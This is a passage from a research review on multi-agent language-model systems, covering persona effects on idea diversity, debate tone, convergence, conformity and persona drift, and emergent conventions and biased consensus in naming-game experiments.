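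### Ideas and research proposals

Personas have worked better when the task is to produce many ideas. Variety is part of the goal there, and the group doesn't have to settle on one correct answer.

Language models often repeat ideas across separate sessions. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the first ideas of ten people covered an average of 14.3 categories, while the first ideas from ten sessions with a model covered 8.7. Creative personas reduced this repetition. When the researchers pooled several ideas from each session, sessions with creative personas covered 23.0 categories, compared with 18.8 for sessions without personas. But the benefit depended on the persona. Switching to a newer model made first ideas more varied with creative personas and less varied with ordinary ones.

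The sessions were separate, so this gain came from making the agents less alike, not from conversation. It is still useful for generating ideas, and it is easy to get by running the personas in parallel.

Dialogue can also make ideas more varied. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) measured the share of ideas that did not duplicate others, across seven research topics. A model that wrote its ideas in one pass scored 0.69. Letting it criticise and revise them raised the score to about 0.77, and giving the agent that proposed and revised ideas a specialist persona raised it to 0.81. Critique without a persona therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025) also reports that giving agents personas clearly changes which ideas a group covers, although this change is not necessarily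 an improvement.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of personas in creative discussion. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal. For each type of group, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, which produced 1,000 proposals.

They measured diversity with the Vendi score. A program first calculates how similar each proposal is to every other one and puts the results in a table. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table (numbers that summarise its structure) after dividing every entry by the number of proposals, the score is

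V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

This score can be read as the effective number of different proposals. A set of 50 identical proposals would score 1, and a set of 50 with nothing in common would score 50. When experts compared pairs of sets, they agreed with the score's ranking 87% of the time.

| Type of group | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers working as equals | 8.08 |
| A senior leader with junior colleagues | 6.93 |
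| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 |
| No roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

Compared with having no roles, one set of personas raised diversity by 45% and another lowered it by 17%. The experts from different fields scored lowest, although a designer might expect them to be the most varied. Their neuroscience proposals kept combining computer models at several scales, changes in the connections between brain cells, and medical applications. The early-career groups proposed work on attention, how the brain replays memories during consolidation, and more biologically realistic ways to train neural networks.

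More diversity came with a small loss of quality. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, gave the experts' proposals the highest average score, 8.50 out of 10, and the early-career groups' the lowest, 7.88. It also rated the early-career proposals the easiest to carry out. The gap between the early-career groups and those without roles was not statistically significant, so the early-career personas increased diversity with little or no loss of quality.

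Chen and colleagues argue that authority reduces diversity because junior agents follow senior ones, but their results only partly fit this explanation. Groups with a senior leader had the second-highest Vendi score, well above groups with no roles. When agents talked as equals, senior personas produced more diversity than junior ones. The researchers take this to mean that expertise reduces diversity only when combined with hierarchy.

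The types of group differed in more than their personas. In a sample of discussions, the early-career agents wrote about 1,200 words per session, while the junior colleagues in leader-led groups wrote about 340. The study also did not include agents with the same personas writing proposals without talking. The five-way comparison therefore shows that roles and structure matter, but not how much of the difference comes from conversation.

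### Does tone make a difference?

There is little research on style alone. To isolate it, an experiment would have to change how agents write while keeping their knowledge and instructions about the task the same, and then score what the group produces.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, comes closest, and uses recent models. Two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction, a hostile one, or no instruction about tone. The instructions covered more than style. The friendly one told agents to concede when another agent had a point, and the hostile one told them to test each position and agree only with good reason.

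Tone had a large effect on how agents responded to one another. Depending on the models, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Another model, which read the replies without knowing the tone instructions, mostly confirmed these reports. Agents given no tone instruction behaved much as they did when told to be friendly.

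The agents rarely changed their own answers. In two-agent debates, they switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns and ended with their original choice in 92% to 97% of cases. In one hostile exchange, both agents rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One attacked two of the other's reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. The other accepted the criticism and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer.

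In a further test, Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose whatever the other had just written. The share of the other agent's replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but that agent changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

The questions had no correct answers, and Qian did not score the quality of the discussions. A blunt tone might still produce better reasons, essays or plans. But if agents keep more than nine in ten of their original answers, tone is unlikely to change a group's vote much. Opinions may also be harder to shift than answers to maths problems, where one agent can point to an error.

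### Different personas or different models?

Different models can bring different knowledge to a group, which personas alone cannot do. Mixing models should therefore help more than mixing personas, provided the weaker models don't make the stronger ones perform worse.

The results so far are less clear than this argument suggests. Kaesberg notes that the gains from ReConcile, the earlier system that gave each agent a different model, grew as it used more models. But Qian cites later work on a method called Self-MoA, which found that combining repeated answers from one strong model can beat combining answers from several models. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two small models, their errors became much less alike but their vote barely improved.

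Qian's experiment shows more directly how mixing models affects discussion. In hostile two-agent exchanges, copies of GPT-5.6 Terra leaned towards disagreement in 12% of replies. Mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from three different companies, did so in 44%. But agents in the mixed pairs changed their answers about as rarely as the copies did. Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences in how models behave. He did not test this, but it agrees with the evidence from tasks where each agent holds different facts.

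Chen and colleagues also formed groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and report that the five types of group kept the same ranking for diversity. The choice of roles therefore seems to matter even when the models differ. It remains unclear whether varying the roles or varying the models helps more when both use the same number of tokens. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two on the same tasks, with agents of similar ability.

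### One model writing all the voices

A single model can play a whole group of personas. In Solo Performance Prompting, which Zhenhailong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model chooses several personas for a task and writes a discussion between them in one response. They found that the method helped GPT-4 but not the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama 2.

When one model writes all the personas, the result can look just like a transcript of several agents. But the personas share one context, so no character can have private information or form an opinion before seeing what the others have written. This makes the voices less independent than separate agents, but no information gets lost between agents, and the program doesn't have to send the same messages to several of them.

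Newer models can also produce long reasoning without writing as several characters. In Tran and Kiela's comparison, a single agent usually matched a debate that had the same limit on thinking. This suggests some of the benefit of a response written in several voices may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the characters.

One model writing every part is therefore a useful baseline for a group with personas. If it performs as well as separate agents with the same personas and the same number of tokens, using separate agents doesn't improve the results. If the separate agents do better, researchers can have a program combine their first answers and see whether the advantage remains without the agents reading one another's messages.

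## Do agents grow apart or alike as they talk?

Agents' answers, opinions and wording usually become more alike as they talk. Some of this would happen without conversation, because agents working alone also change their answers and lose their assigned opinions. The main evidence that agents grow apart comes from group chats between different models, but those results may only reflect habits the models already had.

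### Seven models in a group chat

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had seven open models from 2024 and 2025 plan a project together, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The system prompt gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and listed the other agents, but assigned no roles. The 12 versions of the experiment produced 208 runs and 13,786 messages.

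Two further models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each message for five behaviours:

- writing a short message with no real content, such as "Got it"
- commenting on the conversation itself
- assigning a task to another agent by name
- agreeing with another agent by name
- naming at least two specific technologies

A behaviour counted only if both judges found it. As a check, a person coded 609 of the messages and agreed fairly well with Gemini (average kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect).

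An agent's profile is a list of how often it showed each behaviour. El Kandoussi compared profiles using cosine similarity. For two profiles a and b, this is

Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

The score is 1 if two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, standard prompt | 0.56 |
| Different models, no list of other agents | 0.56 |
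| Different models, no name for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Copies of Llama 3.3 70B, standard prompt | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Different models behaved much less alike than copies of one model, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large. But the prompt mattered just as much. With an empty prompt, the different models were as similar as the copies, although they could still read one another's messages. El Kandoussi concludes that varied behaviour requires both different models and a prompt that tells agents who they are and who else is present. The list of other agents seems unnecessary, though, since removing it alone made no difference. (The section "How much of the behaviour comes from the prompt?" covers prompt effects more generally.)

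Similarity scores can rise even when agents keep their differences. Suppose one agent names technologies in 30% of its messages and assigns tasks in 30%, while another names technologies in 30% and agrees with others in 30%. Their similarity is 0.5. If both start naming technologies in 60% of their messages and nothing else changes, it rises to 0.8. When the agents had real model names, they all wrote more about technologies, which may explain part of the rise in similarity from 0.56 to 0.77.

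The chats also included an eighth model, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the hosting company had withdrawn. Whenever its turn came, the group received an error notice instead of a message. In the 21 runs of the standard version, agents responded to the failure 13 times, in six different runs. They noted the problem eight times, took over the missing agent's work twice and reassigned its tasks three times. El Kandoussi considers these responses emergent because the prompt didn't ask for them. But they were uncommon, and the agents could see from the notice that the model was unavailable. A single agent might respond the same way to such a notice about a partner.

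### Does isolation show that the roles emerged?

El Kandoussi also ran each agent by itself. Only 4.2% of the isolated agents' messages showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in the groups, and four of the five disappeared. El Kandoussi takes this to confirm that the profiles come from interaction rather than from the models' defaults.

The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. An agent without colleagues cannot assign a task to a named colleague or agree with one, and short acknowledgements and comments on the conversation also need a conversation. An agent could easily name technologies when alone, but the share of messages that did so fell from 39% in groups to 4% alone. Being in a group therefore seems to bring out technical detail, but this doesn't explain why the models differed from one another.

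A simpler explanation is that each model has stable habits that appear when a situation prompts them. One model might hand out tasks in any group chat, while another might mostly agree. A mixed group would then look varied and a group of copies would look uniform, even if no agent adapted to the others. The groups of copies also all used Llama 3.3 70B, and copies of another model might be less alike. The similarity scores don't track the agents over time, so they can't show whether the agents grew apart or already differed in their first messages.

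### Replaying a recorded conversation

A *replayed-transcript control* could settle the question. A researcher records some group chats, stops each recording at several points, and asks every model to write the next message. All the models receive the same text, so any difference between their messages must come from the models or from chance. Repeating each request shows how much comes from chance.

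Suppose that in live chats, Llama assigns tasks in 30% of its messages and Qwen in 5%. If they keep those rates when they continue the same recorded chats, the difference is a stable habit. If both assign tasks in 15% of their messages, the difference came from the situations they had been in, such as which agent spoke first. A researcher could also remove a recorded message in which another agent assigns tasks. If Llama then assigns more tasks, agents are adjusting their roles to one another.

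A recorded message has the same effect on a single reply as a live one. Mutual influence takes several turns, because an agent's words must change what the others write, and their replies must change what it writes next. To measure this, a researcher would compare a live chat with a replay in which the agent writes several messages to a recording that doesn't react. The replays need to be short, because the recorded replies soon stop fitting what the agent has written.

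Other researchers have used parts of this design. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes 30 social-deduction games, in which players try to work out one another's hidden roles. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day and replayed it with one player's wording changed. They also replayed the games unchanged to measure how much the results varied by chance. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) changed both the content of recorded messages and the label naming their author. Both changes affected how consistently a Qwen agent chose its moves, but the effects were small or absent in several other models.

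*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents but kept their personas in place. One agent sent 1,148 messages to others with its new history, compared with 53 when it continued with its own. Its wording moved towards the other agent's but stayed closer to its own. This was only one swap, but it suggests that history can strongly influence whom an agent contacts and how often, while persona has more effect on its style.

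### How similar are the words?

*Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) reports some of the most extensive evidence that agents grow more alike as they talk. In 7,500 discussions, groups of two, three or five different models wrote short labels for the themes of online comments. Each model proposed a label, read one-sentence summaries of the others' messages and revised its label over one to five rounds. It then wrote a final label based on the whole discussion.

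The researchers measured shared wording with a score called ROUGE-L. If two labels have m and n words, and the longest series of words they share in the same order has length L, the score is

2L / (m + n)

"Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media" share three words in order, so six of their eight words match and their similarity score is 0.75. Across the study's five prompts, groups of five models averaged 0.46 after one round and 0.53 after five. Labels sometimes lost detail as they converged. In one group, the first labels included "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture", but all five models ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique".

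Parfenova and colleagues also converted the labels into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent ways in which the labels vary. The method compares each label's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. If the labels vary in d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a number x is

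P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

Large ratios indicate a low dimension. The estimated dimension fell from 7.7 to 0.4 in groups of five and from 7.9 to 0.6 in groups of three, but only from 13.6 to 13.1 in pairs.

The researchers interpret the fall as a narrowing of meaning, but estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 are suspiciously low, since even points along a line have a dimension of 1. Near-duplicate labels could produce such estimates, because they make r₁ tiny and the ratio huge. The scores for shared wording add to this doubt. Pairs averaged 0.54 after five rounds, about the same as groups of five, yet the pairs' dimension hardly changed. The study also had no comparison in which models revised their labels alone, and it encouraged agreement by asking for a final label based on the shared discussion.

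Other measures look at the variety of whole conversations. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, combine three of them into one score:

CORE = (H / log K) × (1 − r)^α × (1 − s)^β

H measures how evenly the dialogues spread over types, K is the maximum number of types, r is the share of phrases that occur more than once, and s is the average similarity of consecutive messages. The exponent α describes how often the dialogues reuse common words, and the exponent β describes how quickly they introduce new ones.

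In 5,760 dialogues between pairs of small open models, casual conversations averaged 0.25 on a score for language variety, cooperative ones 0.16 and competitive ones 0.15. This suggests that agents use less varied language when they have a goal, but it doesn't show that they become more alike over time. The exponents used in the score come from the dialogues being scored, so two equally repetitive sets of dialogues can get different scores.

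### Do opinions converge without a conversation?

A good test of convergence includes the same agents working alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues ran such a test with three small models from 2024 in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026). In each run, 25 agents with personas and assigned opinions wrote about a topic such as abortion or immigration for ten rounds. Agents in groups read messages from some or all of the others, while agents working alone read only their own previous message.

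Another model scored each message from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The researchers measured the spread of opinion as the variance of the scores:

σ² = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where N is the number of agents, xᵢ is an agent's score and x̄ is the average.

Agents working alone lost 44% of their variance on average. Groups lost 86% when every agent read every other agent, and 70% and 82% in two sparser networks. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than the same agents working alone. Nearly all the solo loss came between the first two rounds, when the prompt no longer included an instruction to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Much of the solo loss may therefore be an effect of the prompt.

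The average distance from neutral also rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 in solo runs. In 53 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, although the two sides had started out about equal. Compromise would have moved the agents towards the middle. Conversation clearly changed the outcome, but it may have amplified a leaning that the model already had. Fadel and colleagues also tried three sets of instructions for preserving disagreement, but these mostly delayed the collapse by about one round.

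In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reconsidering a multiple-choice question from the effect of peer influence. They took 1,040 questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and asked each agent to answer again under three conditions.

| What the agent received | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Only a request to reconsider | 37.0% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% |
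| The other agents' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Most of the changes in an ordinary debate could therefore happen without any messages. When agents kept their answer after reconsidering alone, they switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time once they saw it. This figure may include some random changes, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

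### What do conformity tests measure?

Researchers call it conformity when an agent gives up its own answer for one that others have given. Many tests follow a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of trials. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, a model sees seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer before it responds.

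These tests combine two influences, since the model sees that others disagree and also reads the same wrong answer several times. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six small models from 2024 first answered a question, then read six lines that all stated the same wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

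| What the model read | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines attributed to numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six lines attributed to nobody | 66.5% |
| Six lines attributed to a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Repeated text alone produced most of the effect, and attributing it to ordinary people did not strengthen it. This may affect how to interpret earlier results. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that conformity depends on the size of the majority, but a larger majority usually repeats its answer more often.

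### Why do personas fade?

*Persona drift* is an agent's gradual loss of the identity its prompt assigned. An early study of groups, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney's *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), gave agents different nationalities and had them debate. About once in every 2,000 interactions, an agent claimed the wrong nationality, most often after the previous message mentioned a nationality that no one in the group had. Agents also sometimes reported opinions after the debate that no one in the group had expressed, so those changes can't be convergence on the group's views.

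Later work found more frequent failures. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent. They counted an agent as echoing if it abandoned its role and took on its partner's, as when a customer booking a room began to talk like the hotel. GPT-4o classified the transcripts, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91% of the cases the reviewers checked. Depending on the model, agents echoed in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, typically after seven or more turns. Models that reason before answering echoed only slightly less often than other models (32.8% versus 37.7%). Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not eliminate it.

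Customers echoed sellers more than sellers echoed customers. If echoing were only copying, as the name suggests, both roles should be about equally vulnerable. A seller who answers questions and offers options resembles the helpful assistant that developers train models to be, so some customers may have been returning to that default voice. Shekkizhar and colleagues also suggest that training data may favour the company's side.

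A long conversation may also weaken the persona simply by adding text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds, possibly because the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the context grows. To measure drift without disturbing the conversation, *SPASM* (2026) asks an agent fixed questions about its persona in a separate call before each turn and compares the responses with the agent's initial answers.

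Agents can also drift away from the default assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a pattern of activity inside models that corresponds to the assistant character. Models stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or philosophical questions about AI.

### Do agents converge on each other or on a default voice?

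Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, addressed this by comparing how a model writes after talking to a copy of itself with how it writes after talking to a different model. Agents debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and the researchers converted their final messages into embeddings. For models A and B, they calculated

C = 1 − (distance after talking to each other) / (distance after each talked to its own copy)

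C averaged 23.6% across 17 pairs of models, so different models moved closer together but stayed distinguishable. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness may arise because messages from the same debate respond to the same points.

Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual final message, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 0.27. Chance inflates these figures, because if a model's debate with its own copy happens to end unusually, a more typical ending in another debate can look like movement towards the partner. The differences between models are more informative than the figures. Models also commented more on the conversation itself when they talked to Claude Haiku, which did this more than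 any other model. This is evidence that agents pick up habits from their partners.

Agents that have never talked to each other can also use similar wording. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), one GPT-5 agent described abstract shapes so that another could identify them. The researchers compared 45 real pairs with artificial pairs, made by matching descriptions of the same shape from different conversations. Almost every turn contained wording that both agents used, in real pairs (97.9%) and artificial ones (98.2%). Among humans, about one turn in five contained shared wording in real pairs, and hardly any did in artificial pairs.

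The agents therefore needed no shared history to sound alike. However, their messages were about eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable, and the scores left little room to detect further adaptation. People and agents differed more clearly in how much they shortened their descriptions. People developed short names such as "the batman" and eventually used only about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%.

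## Can a group form a convention or bias that its members lack?

Groups of agents often settle on a choice that none of their members favours when first answering alone. But researchers can predict many of these outcomes by measuring how a single agent responds to the choices it has seen, so the bias is already present in how individual members react to others.

### The naming game

Much of the evidence comes from the *naming game*, a standard way to study how a community without a leader can come to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language models play it. The journal *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. Each interaction had five steps:

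1. A program picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent received the rules, the permitted names in random order, and a private record of its last five interactions.
3. Each agent picked a name without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
5. The program added the result to both records and picked another pair.

The names were usually single letters. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a wider group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but none to seek agreement across the group. The conversations were minimal, since an agent learned only one letter from each partner and a six-token limit left almost no room to explain a choice.

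The main experiments used groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters. The models were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. With each model, the groups settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 population rounds, a unit of time scaled to group size. Llama 3 groups of 200 agents also reached consensus, at a similar speed.

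### A bias that first choices do not show

If agents have no preference, each letter should become the group's convention about equally often. But when Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred A from the start, and the groups settled on A.

The more surprising results came from a choice between two letters, Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues first measured individual bias by asking agents with empty records to choose a letter, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. They then ran 40 groups per model.

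| Model | First choices of M by single agents | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, yet all the Llama groups strongly favoured M. An undetected preference of a percentage point or so could not explain this, because in a group of 24 it would barely affect which letter started out ahead. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The choice of letters also mattered: when Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won only 24 of 40 runs, which is also consistent with chance.

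To find the source of the bias, the researchers examined how Llama 3.1 agents responded to different records. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. They still chose the two letters about equally often at this stage, but by the third interaction they chose M 56% of the time.

The difference was clearest after two mismatches. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. Agents that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. If the agents had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been the same. The agents therefore had a bias that appeared only after certain histories.

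### How a few agents can overturn a convention

The researchers also tested how stable a convention was once a group had adopted it. They filled every agent's record with successful matches on one letter, then added a *committed minority* of agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
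|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

With the Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q, as its success in the earlier runs suggests. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without a committed minority. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but the figures here vary too much for a single threshold to describe language models. They also come from only three runs per condition for Llama 3 and ten for the other models.

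### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One is that the simulation code makes agreement almost inevitable. In the classic naming game, two agents that match discard every other name they know, which makes another match on the same name more likely. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the code and argue that it makes the agents' later choices trivial.

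Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is *data leakage*, meaning that a model is tested on material that was already in its training data. Researchers have published many studies of coordination games, so the agents may be repeating what they learned from those studies. To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, though the models were less reliable on this question.

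An agent that works out a convention could make the same choices as one that recalls how such games usually go, so researchers can't distinguish the two from the results alone. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a game that the models had definitely never seen, but they doubt that researchers can rule out leakage without strict control over the training data. Replacing the letters with unusual symbols would probably not disguise the game.

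Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that discarding names is a standard part of the game and works only within a pair. If different pairs settle on different letters and stick to them, agreement across the group becomes harder.

Their earlier data also support them here. In some of the records they tested, an agent had matched on one letter but still had the other in memory, so the prompt did not force it to repeat the match. Simple copying would not produce a consensus either. When two agents with different letters each adopt the other's, the number of agents using each letter stays the same. To converge, agents have to take account of several past interactions or treat the letters differently.

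The reply makes several arguments against data leakage, and they are not equally strong:

- **The models believed they were facing one opponent.** Flint Ashery and colleagues asked each model they tested five times whether it was playing a single player or a population, and every answer was a single player. This makes it unlikely that agents were deliberately acting out the known result for large groups. They could still have learned their move-by-move tactics from published research.
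- **Knowing the game does not reveal which letter will win.** The payoffs are the same for every letter, yet groups favoured particular letters, and the favourites differed between models. This is the strongest argument, because no published experiment could have told Llama agents to prefer M to Q.
- **Committed minorities succeeded.** The researchers argue that agents following a script would have kept the established convention. This is weaker evidence, because a player who understands coordination games would also switch once enough partners had done so.
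- **Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure.** This contradicts the idea that agents simply follow the known best move, which is to keep repeating a successful letter. But the pull towards M must still come from something the model learned in training.
- **Recognising a game is different from using that knowledge.** The prompt may override what a model remembers, and in another well-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, models don't behave as people typically do. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that the general point is hard to test.

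The two sides partly answer different questions. Barrie and Törnberg show that the models had already learned to play the game, so the experiment is poor evidence that agents invented the practice of coordinating. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it spreads across a group through purely local interactions, without central control. By that definition, it doesn't matter where the agents learned to play. Recall could explain why the groups agreed, but not why they agreed on M.

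### How a slight preference becomes near-unanimity

A simple model shows how groups can turn a small preference into a strong one. Physicists developed it to describe magnets, and Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies it to language models. Suppose agents choose between A and B in each round after seeing everyone's previous choices. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, so that it runs from −1 (all B) to 1 (all A). In a large group,

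m(t+1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)]

where t is the round, h is an agent's own preference for A, J is how strongly it follows the others, and β is higher when its choices are less random. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

In an invented example, β is 1 and h is 0.1, so an agent that sees an even split chooses A 55% of the time. This table shows how a single agent responds to what it sees.

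| Share choosing A that the agent sees | Chance it picks A, weak following (J = 0.5) | Chance it picks A, strong following (J = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 14% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 67% | 90% |

If agents make their first choice without seeing anyone else's, 55% pick A. The result of each round then determines what they see in the next one.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
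| Weak following | 55% | 57% | 59% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Strong following | 55% | 65% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 98% |

Among weak followers, the majority soon levels off at about 60%, because an agent that sees 60% choosing A picks A about 60% of the time itself. A strong follower that sees the same 60% picks A 73% of the time, so the majority keeps growing. This changes around βJ = 1. Below that, agents respond to a small majority by producing a smaller one, plus whatever their own preference adds. Above it, even a slight preference can decide the outcome for the whole group.

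A small group can still end up with B by chance, despite that preference. When members strongly follow each other's choices, the group moves towards B if the share choosing A falls below about 45%. The first-round share is below this tipping point 26% of the time in a group of ten, but only about 2% of the time in a group of 100. A larger group is therefore more likely to end up with the option its members slightly prefer.

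The same model explains why some conventions are harder to overturn than others. A committed minority needs to make up about 19% of the group to convert the others from A to B, but only about 13% to convert them from B to A.

### A thousand agents choosing between two letters

Öz's news story *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (August 2026) describes an experiment that closely matches this model. The experiment comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title.

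Half the agents started with one arbitrary option and half with another, such as the letters k and z. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others' current choices and prompted it to choose an option. Agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing. The program also kept swapping the two labels at random, so that a preference for one letter could not decide the result.

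With groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

This is the magnet model with no individual preference and with the strength of following included in β, which the researchers call the *majority force*. The group stays divided if β is below 1 and forms a majority if β is above 1. Full agreement requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. This threshold rises with group size because each extra agent is another possible dissenter.

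For most models, the majority force also weakened as the list of choices grew longer. The largest group that could readily agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, the majority force for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the level needed for ready agreement. The program divided a group of 150 Llama 3 agents whenever its members disagreed, and the splitting continued until the groups were small enough to agree.

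De Marzo told Öz that every model followed the same mathematical law, although the 2024 version of the study reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve. The evidence is most limited for the largest groups. For example, only one run with 1,000 agents measured how long GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree.

The study compares these limits with the roughly 200-person limit on informal human groups, but people in those groups have to keep track of relationships, while an agent here only had to read a list and join the larger side. De Marzo himself said the results did not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

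### Biased decisions in debates

Okawa tested whether debates can amplify biases that matter in practice. In one experiment, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios, read one another's proposals and revised their own. In another, groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged which of two answers was better, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from GPT-4. At low temperatures, the investing agents concentrated their portfolios in US companies and the groups of judges favoured answers from their own model, both within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, these biases were weaker and the decisions were better.

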